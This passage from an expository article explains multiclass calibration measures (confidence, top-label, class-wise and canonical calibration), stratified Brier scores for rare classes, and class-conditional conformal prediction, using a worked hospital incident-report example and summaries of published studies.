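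The confidence error is never larger than the top-label error, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Kumar and colleagues prove that, likewise, averaging over a bin never increases the measured error. They construct cases in which a model's probabilities are too low for half of each bin and too high for the other half, so that the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

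Gupta and Ramdas argue against confidence calibration because a confidence is always reported with its predicted class. A patient told "disease 1, 60%" wants to know how often people told the same thing have disease 1. Confidence calibration only ensures that 60% of all patients given a 60% confidence, whatever the disease, have the disease predicted for them.

The pooled figure is useful for some purposes. If the hospital needed to know how many of its 10,000 labels were wrong to budget for checking them, a confidence-calibrated classifier would give the right total. It would not show which labels to check. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) calls ECE the most widely used calibration measure, using ECE to mean the confidence error.

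### Tests on image classifiers

Gupta and Ramdas looked for the same effect in real predictions. They tested a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of equal size. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence.

In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was nearly the same. But within this bin, the network was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8.

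These two figures are rough because nearly 92% of the images were in the top bin, which leaves about 800 for all the others, or around ten for each combination of bin and predicted class. In the top bin, where the evidence is firmer, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01, but it was about 0.05 for predictions of class 4, which made up roughly 8% of the test images.

The researchers repeated the comparison with four networks and with every number of bins from 5 to 25. The top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error.

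Kull and colleagues found a similar pattern in another CIFAR-10 network after *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. Scaling reduced the confidence error from 0.0451 to 0.0078. To test whether the remaining error could be chance, they drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities. The error was larger with 170 of these sets than with the real labels, which gives a p-value of 0.017, so they did not reject confidence calibration at their 1% threshold.

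The corresponding test rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities for class 2 were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for class 4 were systematically off in the opposite direction. A single number can make all the probabilities more or less extreme, but it cannot raise them for one class and lower them for another.

### Which definitions imply which

Canonical calibration implies confidence, top-label and class-wise calibration. If the probabilities are right for every full output, they remain right on average over any group of outputs that share the same probability for a class. Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration for the same reason. If predictions of A, B and C are each right 60% of the time at 60% confidence, so is any mixture of them. Resin and colleagues show that no other implications hold among the four, so neither top-label nor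 class-wise calibration implies the other.

Silva Filho and colleagues give an example of a classifier that is class-wise calibrated but not confidence calibrated. It has 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | True cases of classes 1, 2, 3 | Hard label | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 | 3 | 4 of 10 |
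| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 | 2 | 7 of 10 |

Class 1 has a probability of 0.4 in the first and third rows, and 3 + 5 = 8 of those 20 cases, or 40%, belong to it. Every other probability in the table also matches its frequency. But the predicted label is correct in only 3 + 4 = 7 of the 20 cases with a confidence of 0.4 (the first two rows), or 35%.

The discrepancy arises because class-wise calibration groups the cases where class 1's probability of 0.4 is the highest with those where class 2 has probability 0.6. Class 1 occurs in 30% of the cases where it is the hard label and in 50% of the others. A prediction of "class 1, 40%" is therefore correct only 30% of the time. The classifier is not top-label calibrated either, because top-label calibration implies confidence calibration, which this classifier lacks.

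A classifier can be top-label calibrated without being class-wise calibrated, as an example from Resin and colleagues shows. The classifier gives every case probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for classes 1, 2 and 3, while the true shares are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It always predicts class 1 and is right 40% of the time, so it is top-label calibrated. But the probability it gives class 3 is three times that class's true share, and top-label calibration doesn't measure this because the classifier never predicts class 3. A rare class that is rarely predicted can be badly miscalibrated in the same way.

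Researchers often rank the definitions by strength. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls confidence calibration the weakest notion. Silva Filho and colleagues describe confidence, class-wise and canonical calibration as increasingly strong, but note that their counterexample is a rare exception to this order. Because of that exception, a class-wise check does not strictly replace a check on the predicted class.

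With only two classes, class-wise and canonical calibration are equivalent, but confidence calibration is not equivalent to them. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe all three as equivalent in this case. If diseases 1 and 2 are the only possibilities for Gupta and Ramdas's two patients, the classifier gives disease 1 a probability of 0.6 for patient a and 0.4 for patient b, and it is confidence calibrated even though the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.

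### A model that is always 95% confident

Suppose the hospital's classifier gives the same labels as before but always reports a confidence of 95%. The *surplus* in the table is the number of correct labels minus the number expected at 95% confidence.

| Label | Reports | Correct | Fraction correct | Expected at 95% | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 9,290 | 8,910 | 95.9% | 8,825.5 | +84.5 |
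| B (equipment fault) | 660 | 560 | 84.8% | 627 | −67 |
| C (medication error) | 50 | 30 | 60.0% | 47.5 | −17.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% | 9,500 | 0 |

Each label's precision is the fraction of its predictions that are correct. Overall, 95.0% of predictions are correct, so the confidence error is exactly 0. But predictions of C are correct only 60% of the time, so they are overconfident by 35 percentage points.

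Averages hide this error partly because gaps in different classes cancel. Labels of A are right slightly more often than the model's confidence implies, which gives 84.5 more correct labels than expected. This surplus exactly offsets the shortfalls of 67 for B and 17.5 for C, so a gap of less than one percentage point in the majority class masks a gap of 35 points in the minority class.

The top-label error prevents this cancellation by taking the absolute gap for each label before averaging:

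$$\frac{84.5 + 67 + 17.5}{10{,}000} = 0.0169.$$

The result is still small because each class's gap is weighted by its share of the predictions. C makes up 0.5% of the predictions, so its gap of 0.35 contributes 0.00175, about a tenth of the total. Half of the total comes from A, where the gap is 0.009. The 50 reports labelled C could add at most 0.005 to the top-label error, even if their probabilities were as wrong as possible.

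The unweighted mean over the three predicted classes is (0.009 + 0.102 + 0.350)/3 = 0.154, nine times the weighted figure. Gupta and Ramdas also define a maximum top-label error, the largest gap for any class and confidence, which here is 0.35. Both measures are more sensitive to C than the weighted average, but they depend more on a small number of reports.

*V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that sum to the total. This shows the direction of the error, which the absolute values hide. Applying the same split within each predicted class gives 0.00845 for both overconfidence (B and C) and underconfidence (A). The two are equal because the model's confidence matches its overall accuracy.

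The class-wise error also depends on how the model divides the remaining 5%. Suppose it gives 0.025 to each of the two classes that it does not predict. C then has a probability of 0.95 on 50 reports, 30 of which are medication errors, and 0.025 on the other 9,950, of which 70 are. At 0.025, one would expect about 249. The one-vs-rest error for C is

$$\frac{|30 - 47.5| + |70 - 248.75|}{10{,}000} = 0.0196.$$

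About nine tenths of this error comes from reports not labelled C. Kull and colleagues define the class-wise error as the unweighted mean of these one-vs-rest errors, so each class counts equally. Within each class, however, every report also counts equally, and nearly all reports have a low probability for C. The class-wise error therefore mainly reflects the model overstating the risk of a medication error about 3.5-fold in reports with other labels. The 35-point gap in its predictions of C barely affects the figure.

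### Why canonical calibration is hard to check

Canonical calibration guarantees more than the other definitions. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) consider someone who uses an image classifier to decide whether a picture shows an animal, when cat and dog are the only animal classes. The natural estimate is the sum of the cat and dog probabilities, but class-wise calibration does not guarantee that this sum is calibrated, even though it guarantees that each probability is.

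A constructed example with four equally common kinds of picture shows how the sum can go wrong:

| Predicted: cat, dog, car, bus | True rates: cat, dog, car, bus | Predicted animal | True animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

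Each class is calibrated on its own. For instance, cats occur in 30% and 10% of the pictures in the first two rows, an average of 20%, which matches the predicted probability of 0.2. But the predicted probability of an animal is wrong by 0.2 in every row. This cannot happen in the hospital example, because with three classes "B or C" means "not A", and the probability of "not A" is calibrated whenever the probability of A is.

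Canonical calibration is difficult because it requires collecting cases with the same full output, and there are too many possible outputs. If a classifier rounded every probability to a multiple of 0.1, three classes would allow 66 different outputs, five classes 1,001 and ten classes 92,378. Gupta and Ramdas consider canonical calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

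Gopalan and colleagues prove that no method of sorting the cases can avoid the problem. They compare two sources of data that use the same long list of outputs, with each output equally likely. The calibrated source draws a new true class for every case, using the probabilities in the output. The fixed-label source draws one true class for each output and reuses it whenever that output recurs, so it is far from calibrated. The two sources are indistinguishable until an output repeats.

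By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely after roughly the square root of the number of outputs, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share one of 365 birthdays. The number of clearly different outputs can grow exponentially with the number of classes, and so can its square root. A test that can tell any calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated therefore needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

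The proof concerns confirming canonical calibration. Refuting it can be much easier, because canonical calibration implies the other definitions, so a clear failure of any of them refutes it. For example, the constant-95% model is not canonically calibrated, because only 30 of the 50 reports labelled C are labelled correctly.

Several researchers have proposed a compromise. Gopalan and colleagues define an error that bounds the miscalibration of every group of classes, such as "animal". Checking it doesn't require exponentially many cases, but it becomes much more demanding as the tolerance shrinks. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* (2025) defines an error that lies between a notion that needs exponentially many cases and a less demanding one. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) measures calibration relative to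 the goals of the person who uses the predictions.

### Does top-label calibration ask too much of the data?

Top-label calibration is far less demanding than canonical calibration, but it still divides the data by predicted class, which may leave very few cases for a rare class. One could therefore argue that a pooled estimate from 10,000 reports is better than a separate estimate from 50.

Gupta and Ramdas's own experiments partly support this objection. They recalibrated networks for the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset by replacing the confidences in each bin with the accuracy observed there, separately for each predicted class. Among the 5,000 held-out images, the network predicted one class only 31 times. For a ResNet-50, the top-label error rose from 0.118 to 0.143.

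The same method also worked on a dataset of forest types with seven classes of very unequal size. The researchers held out 40,671 cases, with 183 available for the rarest class. When they required about 100 cases per bin, that class got a single bin, and its top-label error after recalibration was comparable to that of a class roughly 100 times as common. When they used 50 bins for every class, which left fewer than four cases per bin for the rarest, the rare classes had larger errors.

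They also prove that with at least *k* held-out cases per bin, the expected top-label error after recalibration is at most about √(1/(2*k*)). This bound is about 0.10 for 50 cases and 0.07 for 100. They expect the method to be competitive if each class has at least 200 cases.

There may be too little data to correct the probabilities of a rare class precisely, but it is still reasonable to check them. If the hospital's classifier were really right about 95% of its labels of C, getting only 30 of the 50 right would be practically impossible. Fifty reports are enough to detect an error of that size, though too few to tell 95% from 90% reliably. Pooling them with the 9,290 reports labelled A gives a more precise estimate of the combined accuracy of the two labels, but the accuracy of label A is not evidence about label C.

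Class-wise calibration uses every case for every class, and Gupta and Ramdas credit this for the good results of class-wise recalibration on CIFAR-100. But most of the additional cases have a low probability for the class in question, so the shortage can remain at high probabilities. When the hospital's model gives C a probability of 0.95, the class-wise check relies on the same 50 reports as the top-label check.

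Resin and colleagues suggest a less demanding combination of checks, which they expect to suit most applications but have not yet tested in practice. It consists of a single reliability diagram for confidence calibration, a comparison of each class's average predicted probability with its share of the data, and a check in the confusion matrix that the most frequent true class for each predicted label is the label itself.

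The constant-95% model shows how a model can pass all of these checks and still be overconfident on a rare class. Its confidence error is 0, and each label's most frequent true class is the label itself. Suppose that on every report labelled A or B, it gives C a probability of just over 0.005 and gives the rest of the 5% to the other class. On reports labelled C, suppose it gives the whole 5% to A. The average probability of C is then 0.01, exactly C's share, and the averages for A and B are within 1.5 percentage points of their shares. The model's predictions of C would still be right only 60% of the time.

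## Judging reliability by the true class: stratified scores and coverage

Calibration starts from the probability or label the classifier reports and compares it with how often the class occurs. Some researchers use "class-conditional" for a check that starts from the true class and looks at the probabilities the classifier gave to the cases that belong to it. In the hospital example, this means taking all 100 medication errors, whatever labels the classifier gave them, and measuring how much probability it assigned to class C. Recall also conditions on the true class, but it uses only the predicted labels.

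The model that is always 95% confident gave C a probability of 0.95 on 30 of the medication errors and 0.025 on the other 70, which averages to 30%. Researchers disagree about whether a low average like this is a fault in the probabilities.

### The finding that minority cases get too little probability

Wallace and Dahabreh reported in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (2012) that classifiers trained on classes of unequal size systematically underestimate the probability that minority cases belong to their class, even when overall calibration looks good. Their models included boosted decision trees. They attributed the effect to a known bias in logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a case's features into a probability. A journal paper, *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data*, followed in 2014.

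To make the problem visible, they split the Brier score by true class. For a class treated one-vs-rest, with *s* for its probability, *N*₊ for the number of cases in the class and *N*₋ for the number outside it, the *stratified Brier scores* are

$$\text{Brier}^+ = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{y_i=1}(1-s_i)^2, \qquad \text{Brier}^- = \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{y_i=0}s_i^2.$$

The ordinary Brier score is the average of Brier⁺ and Brier⁻ weighted by class share, π Brier⁺ + (1 − π) Brier⁻, so for a rare class almost all the weight is on Brier⁻. Assigning C zero probability on every hospital report gives an ordinary score of only 0.0100 but a Brier⁺ of 1, the worst possible value. In *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021) add Brier⁺ and Brier⁻ and call the sum the *balanced Brier score*.

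Wallace and Dahabreh's remedy combines resampling with *bagging*, which means training many models on random samples of the data and averaging their outputs, in this case probabilities. They draw each sample so that the two classes are equally common, and calibrate a model on it. They report that this drastically improved performance on minority cases without greatly affecting overall calibration. They also propose using the spread of the models' probabilities as further information about uncertainty.

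Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) found the same pattern in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, which compared bagging on rebalanced samples with bagging on samples that keep the natural class proportions. The journal version, *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, covers 36 binary datasets. Rebalancing gave a significantly lower Brier score on the minority class, while samples with the natural proportions did better on the majority class.

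Mosquera and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on two large collections of chest x-rays. Its ordinary Brier scores suggested similar performance on common and rare findings, but for the rare ones Brier⁺ was higher than the ordinary score.

*Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification* reports Brier scores by true class for six models that estimated the probability that a woman's state was normal, low-grade or high-grade. The scores were 0.02 to 0.08 on truly normal cases, 0.64 to 0.80 on low-grade cases, and 0.70 to 0.86 on high-grade cases. The researchers concluded that the models were strongly biased towards the normal state.

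### One thousand indistinguishable reports

Suppose 1,000 reports contain exactly the same information and 100 of them are medication errors. The best possible forecast is then 10% for every report, and this forecast is calibrated.

The same forecast looks poor when judged by the true class. All 100 medication errors get a probability of 10%, so Brier⁺ is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, while Brier⁻ is 0.1² = 0.01. Someone who saw only these two scores might conclude that the model neglects class C, although no forecast from the same information could be better calibrated or have a lower ordinary Brier score.

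The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, with any calibrated model that is not certain. Let *S* be the probability for C and let *Y* = 1 for a medication error. Calibration means that the average of *Y* among reports with probability *S* is *S*, so the average of *S* × *Y* equals the average of *S*². Dividing by the class share π gives the average probability on true members of the class:

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y = 1] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\pi} = \pi + \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\pi}.$$

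The average probability that a calibrated model gives to the true members of a class reflects how well the model tells them apart from other cases. This average equals 1 only if every forecast is 0 or 1. If the forecasts don't vary, as with the 1,000 identical reports, it equals the class share.

Correcting a miscalibrated model can make it look worse on this measure. Suppose the hospital replaces the 95% on the 50 reports labelled C with 60%, the fraction of them that are medication errors. On the other 9,950 reports it replaces 2.5% with 0.7%, which also matches the observed frequency.

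| Probability for C | Average on medication errors | Brier⁺ | Brier⁻ | Balanced Brier | Ordinary Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% if labelled C, otherwise 2.5% | 30% | 0.666 | 0.0024 | 0.669 | 0.0091 |
| 60% if labelled C, otherwise 0.7% | 18% | 0.738 | 0.0008 | 0.739 | 0.0082 |

The corrected probabilities have a better ordinary Brier score but worse Brier⁺ and balanced scores. The original model does better on the 100 medication errors because it overstates the probability of C on every report.

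### Small, or too small?

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) raise this objection against Wallace and Dahabreh in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*. They argue that the evidence largely showed that the minority probabilities were small, not that they were too small. They point to a simulation in which the average probability of the event was about 0.0022 and none of a million cases had a true probability above 0.06. A model that predicted every true probability exactly would still give every minority case a probability of 6% or less.

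They also calculated the size of the bias in logistic regression. In the special case that Wallace and Dahabreh discussed, with *n* cases and a minority share of π, the model's intercept is off by about

$$\frac{\pi - 0.5}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}$$

on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). With 500 cases and a share of 2%, this is −0.049, which lowers a probability of 0.5 to only 0.488. A probability of 2% would fall to about 1.9%. In a dataset the size of the hospital's, with 10,000 reports and a share of 1%, the bias would be about ten times smaller still. It therefore can't explain why minority cases receive probabilities far below 1.

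The formula applies only to logistic regression, so other models may have larger biases, and these need not be against the minority class. An earlier simulation had found that decision trees grown until every group contains a single class, as is common in random forests, tended to overpredict the minority class, in some cases by more than 10%. Phelps and colleagues proved that the bias of such trees can go in either direction, depending on how the data arise.

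Wallace and Dahabreh's models may still have been miscalibrated, but stratified scores alone can't show whether they were. To show that they were, one would have to collect, for example, the cases given about a 10% probability of belonging to the minority class and find that clearly more than 10% of them did.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a more general reason for this. Even forecasts that match the true probabilities have an expected Brier score above zero unless every outcome is certain. The expected score is 0.25 if each case is a coin flip and about 0.17 if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hoessly therefore recommends comparing Brier scores only within the same population. The medication errors and the routine reports are different populations, so a higher score on the medication errors does not by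 itself mean that the predicted probabilities are worse.

The cervical cancer scores are open to the same doubt. A Brier score of 0.70 on high-grade cases is what a model would get by giving each one a probability of 16%. That could be a serious underestimate, or it could be the correct probability for women whose earlier results gave little warning.

### Why the balanced score is lowest at 50%

Giving each stratum equal weight changes which forecast gets the best score. For the 1,000 identical reports, a forecast of *s* on every report has a mean stratum score of

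$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The balanced score is lowest at *s* = 0.5. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, while the correct forecast of 10% scores 0.41. The ordinary Brier score reverses the order, giving 0.25 to the 50% forecast and 0.09 to the 10% forecast. Choosing a model by the balanced score would therefore favor one that gives reports a 50% chance of medication error when only 10% of them are medication errors.

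For a case with true probability *p*, in a class with share π, the equal-weight mean is lowest at

$$s^* = \frac{p/\pi}{p/\pi + (1-p)/(1-\pi)}.$$

This is the probability that would be right if the class and the rest were equally common. For a class with a 10% share, a true probability of 0.10 becomes 0.50, and 0.30 becomes 0.79. A model trained on balanced samples estimates the same quantity, unless its probabilities are later corrected for the changed class shares. Balanced training therefore tends to do well on the balanced score, even when it moves the probabilities away from the observed frequencies.

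The distortion is small where the classes are easy to tell apart. With a share of 10%, a true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.999, and 0.001 becomes 0.009. This may be why Wallace and Dahabreh saw little effect on overall calibration, since the overall distortion depends on how many cases fall between these extremes.

Collell and colleagues kept the natural class shares in training and changed only the rule for choosing a label. They divided each class's predicted probability by the class's share of the data and chose the class with the largest result. They prove that this rule maximises macro recall if the probabilities are correct. It had higher macro recall than bagging on exactly balanced samples in 27 of 36 datasets, so labels for the minority class can be improved without distorting the probabilities.

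Another defect of the equal-weight version is that it is not proper with three or more classes, even when the classes are equally common. The formula in the journal version averages (1 − *s*)² over the true cases of each class, where *s* is the probability of that class, so it ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. If three classes are equally common and the true probabilities for a case are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, reporting them gives an expected score of 0.400, but reporting 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03 gives a better score of 0.387. Brier's 1950 version avoids this because it also includes the probabilities given to the wrong classes.

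### What the strata are good for

The strata do show which cases the error comes from. In the corrected hospital model, the 100 medication errors make up 1% of the reports but account for about nine tenths of the total squared error for C, which the ordinary score of 0.0082 does not show. The stratum for C is the relevant one if the hospital wants to know how well its classifier protects patients affected by a medication error.

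Prati and Johari describe the two strata as the calibration analogues of recall and specificity (the recall of the "no" cases). If a model reports only 0 and 1, Brier⁺ is the fraction of the class's cases that it misses, and Brier⁻ is the fraction of other cases that it wrongly assigns to the class. Like recall, both strata stay the same when only the class shares change. Prati and Johari prove that a score computed from the class shares and the two strata is unaffected by such a change only if it does not depend on the shares.

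Stratified scores therefore work well for comparing two models on the same cases, but they don't measure calibration alone. Mosquera and colleagues note that a high balanced score can come from poor calibration, poor discrimination or both, in either class.

A second argument for weighting is that a missed medication error may be far more serious than a false alarm. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) shows how to include this difference in a score that is still proper. It considers a user who acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold *c*, with a loss of *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a miss. If the true probability is *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c* from acting and *p*(1 − *c*) from not acting, so acting is better exactly when *p* > *c*. Reporting the true probability therefore minimizes the user's expected loss at every threshold.

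Half the squared error equals this cost averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2 = \int_0^1 \text{cost}_c(s, y)\,dc.$$

Zhu and colleagues replace the equal weights with weights that reflect how serious each kind of error is in a particular application. If a miss is about seven times as serious as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/8, and the weights can peak there. As long as every threshold keeps some weight, the true probability still has the best expected score. For the 1,000 identical reports, a prediction of 10% gets the best score under any such weights, however serious a missed medication error is.

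### Coverage by true class

Conditioning on the true class can provide a guarantee about coverage, though it does not produce a calibrated probability. A classifier can return a set of classes instead of one label, and *coverage* is the fraction of cases whose true class is in the set. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use held-out labelled cases to choose the sets so that coverage reaches a target such as 90%.

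The standard coverage guarantee applies to all cases together. The hospital could meet a 90% target by returning the set {A} for every report, because 90% of the reports are routine. Coverage would then be 100% for A and 0% for B and C. Overall coverage is the mean of the per-class coverages weighted by class share, just as accuracy is the weighted mean of the recalls, so high coverage of the largest class can again hide low coverage of the others.

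*Class-conditional conformal prediction* sets a separate threshold for each class. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe the procedure, which for a target of 1 − α goes as follows:

1. Train the classifier, and keep a set of labelled calibration cases that had no part in the training.
2. Give each calibration case a score of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the probability that the classifier gave to the case's true class. A high score means that the true class looked unlikely.
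3. Group the scores by true class. For a class with *n* calibration cases, sort its scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold for the class.
4. For a new case, return every class for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than that class's threshold.

Suppose the thresholds for a 90% target are 0.40 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.98 for C. A class is in the set if its probability is at least 0.60 for A, 0.15 for B or 0.02 for C. A report with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gets the set {A, B, C}, while one with 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets {A}.

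The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case of a class are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions among them. With 19 calibration cases, the threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score, and the new score falls at or below it with a probability of at least 18/20 = 90%. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are miscalibrated.

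### Why a rare class needs at least nine calibration cases

With eight calibration cases, a new case's score is equally likely to fall in any of nine positions among the calibration scores. A threshold set at the largest of the eight therefore covers the new case with a probability of only 8/9, or 88.9%. Coverage of 90% requires the score at position 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the threshold becomes infinite and the class is included in every set.

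With nine cases, the required position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the position of the largest score, so a finite threshold exists. In general, a class needs at least (1 − α)/α cases, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

Nine calibration cases are enough for the 90% guarantee, but the resulting threshold can be unreliable because 90% is the average coverage over all possible calibration samples. When the scores have no ties, the chance that the largest of the nine scores covers less than a fraction *x* of future cases is *x*⁹, so 10% of such samples give a threshold that covers less than about 77%. With 100 calibration cases, coverage typically stays within about three percentage points of the target.

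Sets can also grow when a rare class has plenty of calibration cases. A calibrated classifier often gives true members of a rare class low probabilities, which puts their scores near 1. Covering 90% of them requires a threshold near 1, which adds the class to the sets of many cases that do not belong to it. In the example of 1,000 identical reports, every medication error has a score of 0.90, so including C for any of these errors means including it for all 1,000 reports.

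### Results on long-tailed data

Ding and colleagues tested these methods on two image collections in which a few species have many pictures and most have very few. Pl@ntNet-300K has 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018 has 8,142 species. With a target of 90% overall, they obtained these results on the plants:

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
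| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, probabilities divided by class share | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

With separate thresholds, the average set contains 72% of all the species, and on iNaturalist-2018 it contains 7,430 of the 8,142. Ding and colleagues model two kinds of reader. An expert who always recognises the right species when it is in the set can use a list this long, but someone who picks from it at random would almost never be right.

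Dividing each probability by the class share, as in the second row, raises *macro-coverage*, the unweighted mean of the per-class coverages. Ding and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities were known, no other rule could reach a higher macro-coverage with the same average set size. The method guarantees 90% coverage overall, not for each class, and 180 species still had coverage of 50% or less. A weighted version, which gives priority to chosen classes, raised coverage for the 33 at-risk plant species with only a mild increase in average set size.

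The other method takes a weighted average of each species' own threshold and the shared one. With 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, the average set shrinks from 780 to 7.6 species on the plants and from 7,430 to 55.8 on iNaturalist-2018. The drop is probably this large because the classifier gives rare species probabilities near zero, so a threshold slightly below 1 already excludes them from most sets. The guarantee is weaker, at 80% overall coverage for a 90% target, but coverage stayed close to 90% in the experiments.

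The coverage figures for individual species are imprecise because 69% of the plant species and 90% of the iNaturalist classes have fewer than ten test images. Ding and colleagues repeated the tests on reduced datasets with 100 test images per species and found similar averages across species.

### Classes with no calibration cases

Training often uses up nearly all the pictures of a rare species. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, count a median of three held-out pictures per species on Pl@ntNet-300K and two on iNaturalist-2018. Their method estimates a threshold for a class that has none, using the weights in the classifier's last layer, which has one row for each class. Classes whose rows lie close together are easy to confuse and therefore hard to cover.

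For each class with calibration cases, the method measures how far the class's own threshold lies from the shared threshold. It fits a regression that predicts this difference from features such as the length of the class's row, the row's distance to neighbouring rows and the size of the class. It then applies the prediction to every class, shrunk to about a tenth because a single large error could ruin one class's coverage. Finally, it shifts all the thresholds by the same amount to restore overall coverage.

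Octadion and colleagues tested the regression method on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, after deleting all calibration cases for 300 of them. At an average set size of 1.221, the method raised the lowest coverage among those 300 classes by 0.058 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.110). Choosing thresholds with the help of the test labels would have raised it by 0.140. The best of eight existing methods raised it by 0.016, with an interval that included zero, and two of the eight could not set a threshold for any of the 300 classes. Grouping similar classes by the same features and giving each group one threshold raised it by 0.054, so the regression may add little to the features themselves.

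The improvement is modest in absolute terms. In one of the five random splits, coverage of the worst class rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, still far below the 90% target. Because the average set size was fixed, 43% of the classes lost coverage, by 0.4 percentage points on average, while 11% gained.

On the plants, the method showed a clear gain of 0.019 only when the researchers restricted the test to the 98 of 1,081 species with at least 75 test pictures. On iNaturalist-2018 it made no difference, because the regression predicted the thresholds poorly and the method fell back to the shared threshold. Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, even thresholds chosen with the test labels did not measurably improve worst-class coverage. A lack of improvement on such data is therefore weak evidence against the method.

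The 300 ImageNet classes were rare only in the calibration data, since the network had trained on many pictures of them. When the researchers altered the rows by as much as the rows of truly rare plants differ, the 0.058 gain became a 0.014 loss. The method also doesn't guarantee coverage for each class it is meant to help. Its 90% guarantee applies to overall coverage, for cases drawn from the same distribution as those used in the final shift. No method can guarantee coverage for an individual class that has no labelled cases.

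### How coverage differs from a calibrated probability

Class-conditional coverage of 90% for C means that 90% of medication errors have C in their set. It does not mean that a report with C in its set has a 90% chance of being a medication error. Suppose the hospital's sets include C for 1,500 reports, among them 90 of the 100 medication errors. Coverage is 90%, but only 6% of the 1,500 reports are medication errors.

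The set is more useful to a staff member reading one report when it leaves out C. The 8,500 reports whose sets leave out C include 10 medication errors, or one in 850. Neither this rate nor the 6% follows from the coverage guarantee alone, because both also depend on the class shares and on how often C is included in the sets for reports that are not medication errors. Returning {A, B, C} for every report would give 100% coverage for every class but no information about any report.

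Calibration and coverage also respond differently to changes. If the classifier halved its probability for C on every report, its calibration for C would change, but the procedure would adjust the threshold and the same sets would include C. If medication errors became ten times as common but looked the same as before, coverage for C would stay at 90%, but about 40% of the reports with C in their set would now be medication errors.

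## Measuring calibration error for a rare class

Class-wise calibration is defined over an unlimited supply of cases. But the hospital has only 100 medication errors and 50 reports labelled C, and its estimate of how well C is calibrated depends heavily on how it groups the reports.

### Class-wise ECE and its dilution

*Class-wise ECE* is the binned estimate of the class-wise error over *K* classes:

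$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{k,m}|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_k(B_{k,m})-\bar{s}_k(B_{k,m})\bigr|$$

The bin *B*ₖ,ₘ holds the cases whose probability for class *k* falls in the *m*-th interval. The term *s̄*ₖ is their average probability for class *k*, and *ȳ*ₖ is the fraction of them that belong to the class. The inner sum is the *class error* of class *k*. *h-calibration* (2025) describes equal-width bins as the most common choice.

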